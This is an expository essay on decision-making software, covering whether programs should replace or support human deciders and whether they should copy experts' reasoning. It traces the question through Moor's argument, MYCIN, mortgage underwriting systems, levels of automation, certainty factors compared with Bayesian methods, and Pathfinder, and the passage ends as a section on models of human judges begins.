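# Should AI imitate human reasoning to make decisions, or only support the people who make them?

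## Two questions: who decides, and how the machine reasons

Computer programs have been used in important decisions about people since at least the 1970s. They have advised doctors on which drugs to prescribe, and they have approved mortgages, sometimes without anyone checking the result. For about as long, researchers have disagreed about whether a program should make the decision or inform a person who makes it. They also disagree about whether the program should reason as a skilled person does or in whatever way gets good results. Writers often treat these as one question, as though a machine that reasons like an expert must replace the expert. The example of a loan application shows that the two questions are separate.

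### A loan application handled four ways

Suppose an electrician who became self-employed eighteen months ago applies for a mortgage. She has solid savings and missed one card payment three years ago. In an office without computers, her file goes to an underwriter. In a paper on automating this work, Golibersuch (1995) described the underwriter's job as judging whether a loan is an acceptable risk, given company policy, the borrower's finances and the property's current and probable future value. Golibersuch wrote that underwriters traditionally relied heavily on individual experience.

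Now the lender brings in a program. A programmer might interview the office's best underwriter and write down his habits as rules, such as asking anyone recently self-employed for tax returns, or forgiving a single missed payment if savings would cover six months of instalments. Or the lender might fit a formula to several hundred thousand old loans, then use it to calculate a probability of default from the electrician's figures, say 3 per cent. Only the rule-based program goes through her file roughly as the underwriter would.

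The lender can use either program, the rules or the formula, in two ways. In *replacement*, the program's output takes effect without a person judging the case. In *support*, the underwriter sees the output on his screen and judges the case with its help. This makes four possible arrangements. The lender can move either program from support to replacement without changing its code. Switching from the rules to the formula also doesn't change whose judgement binds the lender.

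All four combinations have existed. *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (Moor, 1979) describes MYCIN, a medical program that applied specialists' criteria and gave its advice to a physician. CLUES, a program at the American mortgage lender Countrywide, also applied experts' knowledge, in this case underwriters', but it could approve loans on its own. *Countrywide Loan-Underwriting Expert System* (Talebzadeh, Mandutianu and Winner, 1995) reports that these approvals were final and that the system was processing more than 8,500 loans a month. *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit, 1985–2015* (Foote, Loewenstein and Willen) finds that during the 1990s mortgage lenders largely replaced human assessments of credit risk with default predictions from empirical models.

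A machine can support people's decisions without reasoning as they do. The textbook *Introduction to Human-Computer Interaction* (2025) recounts interviews with 21 pathologists who used a deep neural network to help them diagnose prostate cancer. This kind of program learns from examples rather than following rules stated by experts. The pathologists needed to learn more about its strengths and limitations to use it effectively.

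The two questions are logically independent, so any answer to "who decides?" can go with any answer to "how does the machine reason?". In practice, one kind of machine may still tend to be used for one kind of job.

The standard terms make the two questions easy to confuse. An *expert system* is a program that draws conclusions from the knowledge of human specialists, usually stored as rules. A *decision support system* is a computer system that informs or advises the person who makes the decision. A program can be both, as MYCIN was, because the first term describes what the program contains and the second describes its job. People sometimes use the terms as names for rival camps, which hides this overlap.

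Clifford, Jarke and Lucas (1985), in *Designing Expert Systems in a Business Environment*, built an expert system for life-insurance underwriting. They defined expert systems in general as providing "decision support similar to that of a human expert". At the end of the paper they asked whether their program would support or replace the human underwriter, but did not answer. O'Leary and Kingston, in *Artificial Intelligence in Business II*, expected artificial intelligence to go further than databases and spreadsheets by taking over "some or all" of the decision process, and they thought expert systems had done this best so far.

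### What it takes to decide

Moor distinguished two senses of deciding. In the narrow sense, it is only selecting a course of action, as when someone picks a card for a conjuror, and can be done by tossing a coin. In the broad sense, it also includes investigating the options, weighing them, and choosing on that basis. Moor held that some computers already decided in the broad sense. He wrote his paper partly to answer the objection a sceptic might raise that only people decide, and that even in the fully automatic office the lender's managers are deciding by means of a tool.

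His example was a program for playing checkers by A. L. Samuel. No known procedure guaranteed a win or a draw at checkers, and Samuel estimated that a search through every possible game would take 10²¹ centuries on a very fast machine. So the program looked a few moves ahead, as people do, and scored the positions it might reach. In its simplest form the scoring formula is a weighted sum:

value of a position = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

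Each *f* measures some arrangement of pieces and squares, and each *w* sets how much that arrangement counts. The program played many games, sometimes against itself, adjusting the weights and trying different features from a stockpile. It started as a poor player but improved until it beat a human champion. Moor saw no reason to avoid calling the program's choices "decisions" just because it used a polynomial. A human player could use the same polynomial, slowly, and we would still say that he decided on his move.

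Nor did Moor think that deciding requires consciousness. Drivers in heavy traffic make complicated choices while thinking about something else.

The remaining objection is that the people who use the computer are the real deciders. According to Moor, this confuses the *ability* to decide with the *power* to decide, which requires the right position and authority. Many people have the ability to make an American president's decisions, but only one person at a time has the power. The president is still a decision maker even though the electorate uses the president to make decisions. In the mortgage office, a program that only advises may have a good deal of ability but no power, and replacing the human decision maker gives it that power. Moor insisted on the word "decision" because he thought that delegating the power to decide means delegating control, and that any milder description would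 hide how much control people were giving up.

The same terms also help identify the opposite deception, in which people present their own decision as a computer's. Moor imagined a company spokesman announcing that a computer had decided on a 20 per cent layoff. The managers had made that decision, and the computer had only worked out which fifth of the staff had the least seniority.

Moor did not discuss an underwriter who clicks "accept" on every recommendation without opening the file. He has the power to decide, and in a narrow sense he uses it, but the program does all the investigating and weighing. By the definitions above, this is replacement because no person has judged the case, though the lender would probably call it support.

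### Whether the machine must reason as people do

To explain how anyone could know that a program decides well, Moor distinguishes clear standards from unclear ones, which he calls "fuzzy." Under clear standards, each decision or series of decisions turns out right or wrong, as when a bet on a horse wins or loses. Under unclear standards, some decisions are hard to judge right or wrong, such as the choice of a career or a professor's grades. Most decisions lie somewhere between these extremes.

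The kind of standard determines what counts as evidence of competence. A gambler can be judged by how often he picks winners, and his explanations hardly matter. Nobody can count a professor's correct and incorrect grades, so one has to judge the professor by the reasons given for each grade. Samuel's program faced clear standards, but Moor still wanted a long record against varied opponents, not just one win over a champion, before calling it competent.

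MYCIN worked where the standards were less clear. It advised physicians on antimicrobial drugs for hospital patients with bacterial infections, often before a laboratory could identify the bacteria for certain. It prompted physicians for test results, the site of the infection, allergies, and kidney and liver function, then checked this information against more than 200 rules, each of which linked a set of conditions to a conclusion or an action. A physician could ask why the program needed a piece of information or how it had reached a conclusion, and it would use its rules to explain. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommended treatments acceptable in 75 per cent of cases. That figure measures agreement with experts rather than cures, and Moor pointed out that the experts disagreed among themselves about some treatments. He valued MYCIN because a physician could check its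 reasons without knowing its overall record.

The lender can judge its decision on the electrician's loan by whether she repays, but only if it approves the loan. If it turns her down, nobody finds out what she would have done. Decisions can also go unchecked through lack of interest. Clifford and colleagues found that the life-insurance underwriters they studied got no feedback on how their cases had turned out, although the company had the information. An outside observer could have used it to judge their decisions, but the underwriters were working as if the standards were unclear.

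Moor concluded that it is usually not much help to ask whether a computer decides on the same basis as a human being. The answer can be yes or no, depending on which features one compares. Samuel's program looks ahead as a human player does, but it scores positions with a polynomial, which a human player does not. Moor thought what matters is whether the computer's basis reliably produces good decisions, along with good justifications where those are relevant. He added that if a computer ever exceeds human competence at some kind of decision, its basis will very likely be different from ours.

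Moor was arguing against the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who had written that computers might sometimes reach "correct" judicial or psychiatric decisions, but always on bases that no human being should accept. Weizenbaum thought computers would always be outsiders to human affairs. Moor replied that being an outsider is a problem only if the outsider lacks information. A physician from abroad may know more about a community's illnesses than anyone who lives there, and a computer that cannot get an infection may still be very good at choosing treatments for one.

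I think the honest reading is that Moor wins where the standards are clear and only partly wins elsewhere.

When standards are unclear, people check a machine by judging whether its justifications are acceptable. This brings back a demand for something human-like, but in the reasons the machine gives rather than in its inner workings. MYCIN used the same rules to produce both its advice and its explanations. But a machine that computes its answer one way and composes its reasons another way could pass Moor's test with reasons that had nothing to do with the answer. Moor did allow that looking inside a program is useful in practice, because good general performance can conceal bugs.

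### Imitating answers, steps and persons

"Imitating human reasoning" can mean *output imitation*, which is giving the answers a human would give by any method, or *process imitation*, which is reaching answers by the steps a human would take. If the lender fits a formula to its underwriter's past approvals and refusals, the result is output imitation. Rules taken from interviews with him are an attempt at process imitation, and they succeed only as far as he can describe what he does. A formula fitted to repayments is meant to predict the same outcome the underwriter was trying to predict, without imitating anyone.

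The life-insurance project shows how these mix in practice. Clifford and colleagues worked with one senior underwriter, who handled policies of up to about $250,000 and took referrals from his coworkers when a case needed medical judgement. They met with him for six months before writing any code. He brought in applications and explained his decision on each, and the designers turned his explanations into rules. Then they ran the program on more applications, looked for its errors with him, and added rules to correct them.

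Some of an underwriter's knowledge does not fit a points table. The company's medical guide assigned points to each condition, and more points generally meant a more expensive policy. Underwriters also rejected applicants who had both a history of mental problems and no job. A program that only added up points would miss this combination, because neither fact scored highly alone.

The designers built the program by process imitation but tested it by its output. On eight applications, which the underwriter chose to cover a broad range of types, it performed comparably to him. The designers acknowledged that eight is a very small number, and the program so far handled only the preliminary decision about which medical and financial reports to request. A more serious problem is that underwriters never learned how their cases turned out, so the match shows that the program had captured this underwriter's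 practice, but not whether his practice was good.

It also matters whom a program imitates. The insurer wanted sound underwriting and used one underwriter to represent the whole trade. This was partly a technical necessity. According to Clifford and colleagues, designers of expert systems generally agreed that they could not yet build one if they had to settle disagreements between experts. The team had first considered policies worth millions, but gave up on them because a committee decided those. A faithful copy of one expert includes his quirks, which an insurer would want to remove as errors but which a program may need to preserve if it is meant to decide as a particular patient would have decided for herself.

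### Decisions with and without a procedure

Managers and engineers asked instead which decisions a machine could take over at all. Gorry and Scott Morton (1971), in *A Framework for Management Information Systems*, gave an answer that a lot of later work on decision support took up. They built on the work of the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon, who had placed decisions on a continuum from routine ones, which have a definite procedure, to novel ones, where people must rely on general intelligence. Gorry and Scott Morton called the ends of this continuum *structured* and *unstructured*.

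They also borrowed Simon's division of a decision into phases. "Intelligence", in the military sense, is the search for situations that call for a decision. "Design" is working out possible courses of action, and "choice" is selecting one. A decision is fully structured if there are explicit rules for all three. Their example was reordering stock when demand, delivery times and costs are predictable. Stock falls below a set level, which reveals the problem, and a formula then gives the amount to order. The textbook version is

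Q = √(2DS/H)

where *D* is yearly demand, *S* the fixed cost of placing an order and *H* the cost of holding one item for a year. Nobody needs to deliberate. At the other end they put mergers and new products. For a decision with no structure in any phase, they thought, a computer could only provide data and useful ways of displaying it. In between lie semi-structured decisions, with one or two phases that resist rules, and there they saw the most promise for people and machines working together.

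The electrician's application is semi-structured. Comparing her income with the instalments is routine, but noticing that her accounts look odd may not be. Devising an offer that suits her is not routine either. It could be, perhaps, a smaller loan now with a review after another year of trading.

A decision is structured if someone can write down a procedure for making it beforehand. This is different from having clear standards in Moor's sense, which means that someone can judge the result afterwards. Betting on horses has clear standards but no dependable procedure. A school can set a rigid procedure for grading essays, and people may still argue over whether the grades are right.

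Gorry and Scott Morton thought the boundary could move. Well-paid middle managers had once reordered stock, and their skill made a real difference to profits. By 1971 the formula did better, on average, than most of them for standard items. Gorry and Scott Morton denied that this meant replacing managers, arguing that for every problem solved there are ten more to solve. That may be true of managers as a class, but the formula had still taken over the reordering decision.

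### Support and replacement as the ends of a scale

The four arrangements for the electrician's loan treated support and replacement as a simple pair. Real offices have many settings in between. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offered a framework for choosing which functions of a system to automate and how far. It uses a ten-level scale that goes back to earlier work by Sheridan and Verplank. For the mortgage office, the levels come out like this:

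| Level | What the program does with the application |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the underwriter does all the work |
| 2 | Lists all the options, such as approving, refusing or offering less |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the underwriter approves |
| 6 | Gives the underwriter a limited time to veto, then carries it out |
| 7 | Carries it out, then always informs the underwriter |
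| 8 | Carries it out, and informs the underwriter if he asks |
| 9 | Carries it out, and informs the underwriter only if its own criteria call for that |
| 10 | Does everything and takes no account of the underwriter |

The step from level 5 to level 6 deserves the most attention because the underwriter's silence no longer blocks a decision but lets it through. If he goes to lunch, the electrician's application waits at level 5, but at level 6 the loan or the refusal goes out without him. A lender could make that change with one line in a settings file, and the underwriter would keep the same title and screen.

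Parasuraman and colleagues also divided the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation. The lender might let software fetch the credit report and compute the risk unaided, but have it only recommend a decision and leave a clerk to send the letter. Automating the early stages can also have consequences. The life-insurance program only chose which reports to request, but each report could cost the company money and take time, and an applicant kept waiting might go to a competitor.

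CLUES replaced human underwriters for some applicants and supported them for others. It could approve a loan outright but could not refuse one, so any application it did not approve went to an underwriter. A person might therefore never review a salaried applicant with a spotless record, but would probably review the electrician because of her short trading history.

The number of decisions they must make pushes lenders and insurers up the scale. Clifford and colleagues noted that the insurer made hundreds of underwriting decisions a day, which left no time for long exchanges between underwriter and machine. But they also wrote that many people doubted anyone would trust an expert system to make complex decisions alone. An office that chooses level 5 but gives the underwriter thirty seconds a file resolves this conflict only nominally.

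Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects that a single scale makes every gain in automation look like a loss of human control, when designers can aim for high levels of both. For example, an underwriter's software might gather every document and recalculate the risk each time he changes the size of the loan. Much of his work is then automated, but he still has a lot of control. Dividing the work into stages partly answers this objection, since the software does nearly everything in the early stages and the underwriter makes the decision.

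A more damaging criticism is that models of this type may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. Jamieson and Skraaning, in an exchange with another human-factors researcher, Kaber, agree with him on this, and also that the models' predictions often fit poorly with observations in real settings. The scale can still show who is supposed to do what with the electrician's file, but it is a poor guide to whether the underwriter at level 5 will read it.

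## Copying experts or correcting them

In the 1980s, builders of expert systems argued over how a program should handle uncertain evidence. Some wanted it to weigh evidence roughly as a specialist does. Others thought that specialists know a great deal about their subject but weigh evidence badly, so a program should use their knowledge but weigh the evidence differently.

Psychologists already had names for the two standards. A *descriptive model* shows how people judge and choose, and a *normative model* shows how they ought to. For choices under uncertainty, the usual normative model is decision theory. Under this theory, a person's degrees of belief must obey the rules of probability, and the person should choose the option with the highest *expected utility*, which is the average value of the option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Lehner and Adelman wrote a tutorial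 to introduce the psychological research to knowledge engineers, who turn what experts know into programs.

If the mortgage underwriter gives too much weight to a single missed payment, a program that copies him will too. A normative program would ignore his habit and combine the probability that an applicant like the electrician defaults with what the lender stands to gain or lose. This works only if somebody can supply a sound estimate of that probability.

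Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani (1992), in *Toward Normative Expert Systems*, argued for correcting experts. A program that mimics specialists tends to repeat their mistakes, though they accepted that it can help a beginner or remind a tired user of something he has forgotten.

They call these "mistakes", and not just another style of thinking, because people who break the rules of decision theory can be made to lose money and get nothing in return. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If he has A, he will pay a little to exchange it for C, a little more to exchange C for B, and a little more to get A back. He then has what he started with, but less money. A similar proof shows that anyone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. These arguments show that beliefs and preferences should be consistent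 with each other, but not that consistent beliefs are true.

### How MYCIN added up evidence

The best-known alternative to probability came from MYCIN, the program that advised physicians on antimicrobial drugs. Its designers, Shortliffe and Buchanan, attached a *certainty factor* to each rule. This is a number between −1 and 1 that gives how far the rule's conditions, if they hold, should lower or raise belief in its conclusion. When two rules support the same conclusion with positive factors *x* and *y*, the program combines them like this:

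combined factor = x + y(1 − x)

Suppose one finding supports a particular infection with a factor of 0.6 and another supports it with 0.5. The first leaves a gap of 0.4 before certainty, and the second closes half of that gap:

0.6 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8

The formula is attractive because the order of the findings doesn't matter, the total never goes above 1, and nobody has to say how common the infection is.

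But the formula gives 0.8 even if the second finding only repeats the first. If a nurse records a fever at noon and a doctor copies it into his notes, two rules that each use one of these records will count the same fever twice. Real findings are rarely exact copies, but they often overlap. Whoever writes the rules can avoid double counting by putting overlapping findings into a single rule, but only if they notice every overlap among several hundred rules.

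That spoils one of the main attractions of rules, that an author can add or remove one without changing the rest. This is safe in logic. If two lines are parallel, they never meet, whatever else we learn about them. Heckerman and colleagues used a medical example to show why it fails for uncertain evidence. In their example, a rule treats peritonitis, an inflammation of the lining of the abdomen, as support for appendicitis with a factor of 0.7. If a patient has vaginal bleeding, a ruptured ectopic pregnancy becomes more likely, and so does peritonitis, which the rupture would cause. The rule then raises belief in appendicitis, when belief should fall because the pregnancy already accounts for the peritonitis. In *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems* (1991), Henrion, Breese and Horvitz called the belief that uncertain rules can stand alone a dangerous "myth of modularity".

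### The same evidence under Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a disease D after a finding E:

P(D | E) = P(E | D) × P(D) / P(E)

P(D) is the *prior*, the probability of the disease before anyone looks at the finding. Suppose 1 per cent of patients have a disease, and a test detects it in 90 per cent of those who have it but gives a false alarm in 9 per cent of those who don't. Out of 1,000 patients, 10 have the disease and 9 of them test positive. Of the other 990, about 89 also test positive. So about 98 patients test positive and 9 of them have the disease, which means a patient with a positive result has about a 9 per cent probability of having it.

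Many people expect a figure close to 90 per cent because they focus on the accuracy of the test and forget how rare the disease is. Heckerman and colleagues reported that physicians often forget this prior probability too.

It helps to write the rule in odds:

odds after the finding = likelihood ratio × odds before it

The *likelihood ratio* measures how much more often the finding occurs with the disease than without it. Here it is 0.90/0.09, or 10. The odds of disease before the test are 1 to 99, so afterwards they are 10 to 99, which is again a probability of about 9 per cent.

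Heckerman had found that a certainty factor can be read as a likelihood ratio on a different scale. For a finding that favours the disease, with likelihood ratio λ,

certainty factor = (λ − 1)/λ

On this scale the positive test has a certainty factor of 0.9, yet the patient probably doesn't have the disease. In a clinic where half the patients have it, the same test, with the same factor, would give a probability of about 91 per cent. The factor itself wasn't wrong, because the designers of MYCIN meant it as a change in belief and not as a probability. The error came when MYCIN suggested a treatment. As Henrion and colleagues pointed out, it then used the factors in place of the diseases' relative probabilities, and so in effect treated all infections as equally common, although some diseases are many thousands of times more common than others.

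The translation also shows where the 0.8 comes from. Factors of 0.6 and 0.5 correspond to likelihood ratios of 2.5 and 2. Multiplying these gives 5, which corresponds to a factor of 0.8. So MYCIN's formula gives the Bayesian answer for two findings that are independent once we know whether the patient has the disease. If the second finding is a copy of the first, its likelihood ratio given the first is 1, and the combined factor should stay at 0.6. Certainty factors still relied on the assumption of independence but made it harder to see. Shortliffe, one of MYCIN's designers, came to share much of this criticism. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, he and Heckerman set out the model's limits and recommended a replacement based on probability.

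### Why builders had given up on probability

The first diagnostic programs, in the 1960s and early 1970s, used Bayes' rule, but applying it in full required too many probabilities. With 10 possible diseases, any of which may occur together, and 10 findings that are each present or absent, it takes more than a million. Builders therefore assumed that each patient has only one of the diseases and that the findings are independent of one another given the disease. This simplified method, which critics called "Idiot's Bayes", needs only 109 probabilities.

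Henrion and colleagues cite a program by de Dombal and his colleagues that diagnosed acute abdominal pain correctly in over 90 per cent of cases, compared with 65 to 80 per cent for expert physicians. Enthusiasm for such programs still faded in the early 1970s. Researchers expected the false assumption of independence to reduce accuracy more as programs covered more diseases, and one group found that accuracy did fall as they added findings. Henrion and colleagues also blamed clumsy interfaces and programs that didn't fit doctors' working habits. Rules seemed a natural way to store what experts said, and many of the researchers who adopted them knew little about decision theory.

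Some supporters of certainty factors, and of fuzzy set theory, which gives exact meanings to vague words such as "tall", defended these methods as better models of human thinking. Psychologists had shown that people don't follow probability theory, so these supporters thought a different calculus might describe what people do. Henrion (1986), in *Should we use Probability in Uncertain Inference Systems*, had already argued that the criticisms of probability were largely misplaced. With Breese and Horvitz, he replied to the psychological defence that there was almost no evidence that the alternatives described human judgement any better, and that even if they did, the aim was to improve human reasoning rather than replicate it. Similarly, calculators are useful because they don't make the errors we make in mental arithmetic.

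The second answer is stronger than the first, which better psychology could overturn. But the calculator comparison assumes that everyone agrees on the right answer and that the numbers to enter are available. An expert system has to get most of its numbers from the expert.

*Decision Theory in Expert Systems and Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Breese and Henrion, 1988), the longer survey from which the 1991 article came, presented the tools that were making probability practical again. The main one is the *belief network*, a diagram with a node for each uncertain quantity and an arrow wherever one quantity depends directly on another. A missing arrow marks an assumption of independence, which readers can see and dispute. The builder needs probabilities only for each node given the nodes that point to it. An *influence diagram* adds nodes for decisions and for how much the decision maker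 values the outcomes.

These methods still rely on the expert's judgement, but they break one hard judgement into many easier ones. A physician finds it easier to say how often a disease produces a symptom than how strongly the symptom points to the disease, because the second depends on how common all the other causes are. MYCIN's rules required experts to make the harder judgement, whereas a Bayesian program can take the easier one as input and use Bayes' rule to calculate the harder one. So descriptive psychology remained useful to the normative side as a guide to which questions people can answer well.

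### Apple trees and motorcycle engines

One way to test the two approaches is to build both for the same task. Henrion and Cooley (1987), in *An Experimental Comparison of Knowledge Engineering for Expert Systems*, did this for the diagnosis and treatment of root disorders in apple trees. They built a rule-based expert system and a decision analysis in the form of an influence diagram, then compared how each represented uncertainty and preferences and how much effort each took.

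A grower needs to know what is wrong with a tree and whether a treatment is worth its price, and the second question depends on the grower's preferences. An influence diagram explicitly represents the value of the tree and the cost of treating it. In a rule-based system, a rule to treat the tree may include somebody's view of that trade-off without stating it, and a grower with cheaper trees could not easily change it.

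Henrion and Cooley also contrasted the attitudes behind the two approaches. The builder of an expert system treats human reasoning under uncertainty as the ideal to emulate, while the decision analyst considers it unreliable and tries to improve it. Their study gives a concrete example of this disagreement, but a case study with a single expert can't establish which approach makes better decisions in general. The results depend too much on the expert and on the skill of the people building each system.

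Kalagnanam and Henrion's *A Comparison of Decision Analysis and Expert Rules for Sequential Diagnosis* compares two ways to choose the order in which a mechanic should test the parts of a faulty motorcycle engine. One used rules of thumb from expert mechanics, and the other calculated the best order from estimates of how often each part fails and how long each test takes. The calculated order reduced the expected time to a diagnosis by an average of 14 per cent compared with the mechanics' rules.

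An invented example shows how such a gain arises. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that the fault is in part A, which takes 20 minutes to test, and a 20 per cent chance that it is in part B, which takes 5 minutes. Testing the likelier part, A, first and then B if necessary takes 20 + 0.6 × 5 = 23 minutes on average. Testing B first takes 5 + 0.8 × 20 = 21 minutes. Starting with B is faster on average because it gives a higher chance of finding the fault per minute spent.

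The optimal order was bound to do at least as well as the mechanics' rules, because it was scored on the same estimates used to derive it. The size of the gap is more informative, as is the fact that the result held up when Kalagnanam and Henrion allowed for errors in the estimates. A saving of 14 per cent is worth having, but it also means that the mechanics' rules were fairly good.

### Pathfinder

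The fullest test came from Pathfinder, a program that helps pathologists diagnose lymph node diseases from tissue under a microscope. Researchers at Stanford University and the University of Southern California began work on it in 1983. The program covered more than 60 diseases, some harmless and some fatal, and more than 100 visible tissue features. General pathologists find this work difficult. Heckerman and colleagues cited a study of almost 9,000 cases of malignant lymphoma in which specialists had to change up to 65 per cent of the general pathologists' diagnoses for certain diseases.

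The team built its first version with logical rules and only later came to favor probability. The rule-based version annoyed their expert, the pathologist Bharat Nathwani, because it worked through its rules in a fixed order and asked questions irrelevant to the diseases still being considered. The team also considered fuzzy methods but found that specialists meant different things by the same words. One called a certain type of cell "rare" if there were one to five in a given area, another if there were one to ten. Four specialists then agreed on exact definitions where they could, and Nathwani settled the rest.

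The next version used a form of Dempster–Shafer theory, a method in which an expert assigns degrees of support to sets of hypotheses. Nathwani was satisfied with its diagnoses. The team then switched the program to simple Bayesian scoring, which relies on independence assumptions, and didn't tell him. After several cases he exclaimed that the program had become much more accurate. A later formal study confirmed his impression, finding that the simple Bayesian method agreed with the expert more closely than either the Dempster–Shafer method or certainty factors.

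The normative method, which uses probability, agreed most closely with the expert, even though it was not meant to reproduce his steps. Probability can therefore be a way to imitate an expert's conclusions. But the result covers only one expert in one specialty, and it doesn't show whether he was right.

Heckerman then built a belief network that dropped the assumption of independence. For example, in certain diseases, tissue with many follicles (round clusters of cells) is much more likely to have damaged channels between them, but the old version counted these as two separate pieces of evidence. Heckerman and Nathwani (1991) compared the two versions in *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder*, using 53 cases taken in sequence from a library of those that community pathologists had referred to Nathwani. A less specialised pathologist looked at the slides and entered what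 she saw into both programs, and each produced a list of diseases with probabilities. Nathwani, who could not tell which list came from which program, rated from zero to ten how well each matched his own beliefs given the same reported features.

The ratings don't show how much a difference matters to a patient. To measure that, Heckerman and Nathwani calculated an *inferential loss* for each case:

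loss = EU(diagnosis from Nathwani's probabilities) − EU(diagnosis from Pathfinder's probabilities)

EU is the patient's expected utility, in both cases worked out with Nathwani's probabilities. The unit is the *micromort*, a one-in-a-million chance of death.

| | Findings assumed independent | Belief network |
|---|---|---|
| Time to build | about 48 hours | about 85 hours |
| Probabilities the expert supplied | 16,620 | 13,736 |
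| Mean rating out of 10 | 7.99 | 8.94 |
| Best diagnosis matched the expert's | 47 of 53 | 50 of 53 |
| Mean loss per case | 340 micromorts | 16 micromorts |

At Nathwani's valuation of $20 per micromort, the better version was worth about $6,000 more per case to a patient, so the extra work would pay for itself after three cases.

Nathwani rated the network higher by more than 1.5 points in twelve cases. The dependencies helped in eight of those, but the pathologist had reported dependent findings in only three of the eight. In the other five, the network had helped Nathwani give better probabilities. Without it, when asked for the colour of certain cells in a given disease, he had to average in his head over the types of cell that might be present. The network let him give the probability of each type, then the colour for each type, and did the averaging itself.

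The evaluation gives better evidence that the belief network outperforms the simpler model than that it matches an expert. Heckerman and Nathwani claimed "strong evidence" that the program was at least as accurate as Nathwani. But the program was scored against his judgement, so his own loss was zero by definition and the program could at best tie with him. Failing to find a clear difference in 53 cases is weak evidence that there is none. The comparison of the two models' losses also rests on few cases, because the simpler model could have had a loss in only six of them. A difference that large would arise by chance about 8 per cent of the time. The ratings gave a much clearer result.

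Heckerman and Nathwani did not judge the two programs against the patients' true diseases. In an earlier study, they had found that a non-specialist pathologist made errors in recognising features on the slides that were large enough to hide the difference between the programs completely.

Applying Bayes' rule correctly also didn't protect the program from errors in Nathwani's probabilities. While building the first version, he had said that a certain cluster of cells never appears in most of the diseases. During an evaluation he saw small numbers of these clusters where he had said there would be none. He watched for them in his daily work over the following year and then changed his probabilities.

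### What experts do well

These results don't rule out copying experts in some fields. The psychologist James Shanteau argued in *Competence in Experts* (1992) that research had made experts look worse than they are by concentrating on fields where they do badly. Weather forecasters and livestock judges perform well, while clinical psychologists and parole officers often don't. He attributed the difference mainly to the task. Experts do well when what they judge is fairly stable, similar problems recur, and they find out whether they were right. By this test, the life-insurance underwriters who never learned how their cases turned out were poor people to copy, however well regarded they were in the office.

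Heckerman and Nathwani observed that specialists in pathology often take in many features at once and reach a diagnosis immediately. When asked which features they saw, they mostly name those that confirm the diagnosis. Their perception is excellent, but their accounts are an unreliable guide to how they reached the diagnosis, which is a problem for AI meant to imitate their reasoning.

A more radical objection came from research on *naturalistic decision making*, the study of experienced people at work under pressure. Gary Klein had interviewed fire crew commanders and found that they seldom compared options. A commander recognised a fire as a familiar kind, thought of an action that usually worked, imagined carrying it out, and went ahead if he saw no problem. In a chapter of *Decision Making in Action* (edited by Klein, Orasanu, Calderwood and Zsambok, 1993), Beach and Lipshitz argued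 that classical decision theory is the wrong standard for evaluating and aiding most human decisions. They objected that it treats decisions as choices among gambles, which most are not, and that when people depart from it, researchers blame the people instead of questioning the theory. On this view, an aid should help a commander see what kind of fire he is facing, and a program that asks him for probabilities and utilities will hinder him.

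The objection is convincing about what a commander can use while a building burns, but less convincing as a defence of unaided judgement everywhere. People who manage without comparing options might still do better if they compared them, and a pathologist examining a slide has time to try. Recognition also depends on having learned from results, so Shanteau's conditions apply here too. A doctor who relies on recognition to diagnose the disease from a positive test would be wrong about ten times out of eleven in the example above.

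Jean-Charles Pomerol's *Artificial intelligence and human decision making* (1997) helps show what each side had right. It divides decision making into *diagnosis*, working out what the current situation is, and *look-ahead*, working out what may follow from each possible action. Pomerol thought that artificial intelligence had done a lot for diagnosis, through expert systems and programs that match new cases to old ones, but had neglected look-ahead, which involves uncertainty about the future and the decision maker's preferences.

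When the electrician applies for her mortgage, an experienced underwriter may recognise her kind of business almost at once, and a program could learn to do the same from past files. But to decide whether to offer her a smaller loan, he has to consider what happens if her work dries up next winter or interest rates rise, and how much risk the lender wants to take. People easily miss such possibilities, and describing how they miss them doesn't help. The division between diagnosis and decision isn't exact, since the 1 per cent prior belongs to diagnosis and people get that wrong too. But it explains why naturalistic researchers and decision analysts could both be right about the people they had studied.

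### Whose preferences the program uses

The normative side had the stronger argument about how to combine evidence. Certainty factors turned out to be a less flexible form of probability under another name, and nobody showed that they matched human thought more closely. A program has no reason to copy an expert's neglect of priors, but it still has to copy a great deal else. Pathfinder took 13,736 numbers from one man and followed the same cycle as a physician, who notes some features, lists the diseases they suggest, and then looks for whatever would best narrow the list. It used normative methods within each step.

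None of this determines who should make the decision, and decision theory itself shows why. Heckerman and colleagues described a patient with a 90 per cent chance of mononucleosis, which is harmless by comparison, and a 10 per cent chance of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer. Treating the cancer at once improves the chance of survival if she has it. But the treatment is harsh and likely to leave her sterile. Let *L* be how bad it would be for her to delay treatment she needs, and *T* how bad it would be to have treatment she doesn't need. Expected utility favours treating her now if

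0.1 × L > 0.9 × T

that is, if *L* is more than nine times *T*. A woman who badly wants children may put the ratio at five, and another may put it at fifty. They have the same slide and the same probabilities, and they should make different choices. No further accuracy about lymph nodes will settle it.

The utilities in the program were Nathwani's. He had imagined having each disease and being misdiagnosed, then stated what risk of immediate, painless death he would accept to be healthy again. The team chose him partly because he understood the consequences of each error. Working out utilities for every patient would have taken far too long.

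Heckerman and colleagues found that replacing one patient's utilities with another's could significantly change the recommended diagnosis, but hardly changed Pathfinder's advice on which feature to examine next. So they let Pathfinder advise on what to examine but not recommend a diagnosis. They had the formula for recommending one, but withheld it because they regarded the pathologist as a provider of information and hoped that the patient and all the physicians involved would one day use a shared model to choose the treatment together.

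## Models of human judges that outperform the judges

Pathfinder needed thousands of probabilities from its expert. Psychologists had already found a way to improve on a person's judgement with much less work. They fitted a simple formula to the person's past judgements and used it in the person's place. Such a formula is a *model of the judge*, where "judge" means anyone who makes judgements. It often predicts better than the person does, even though fitting it uses no data on how the cases turned out.

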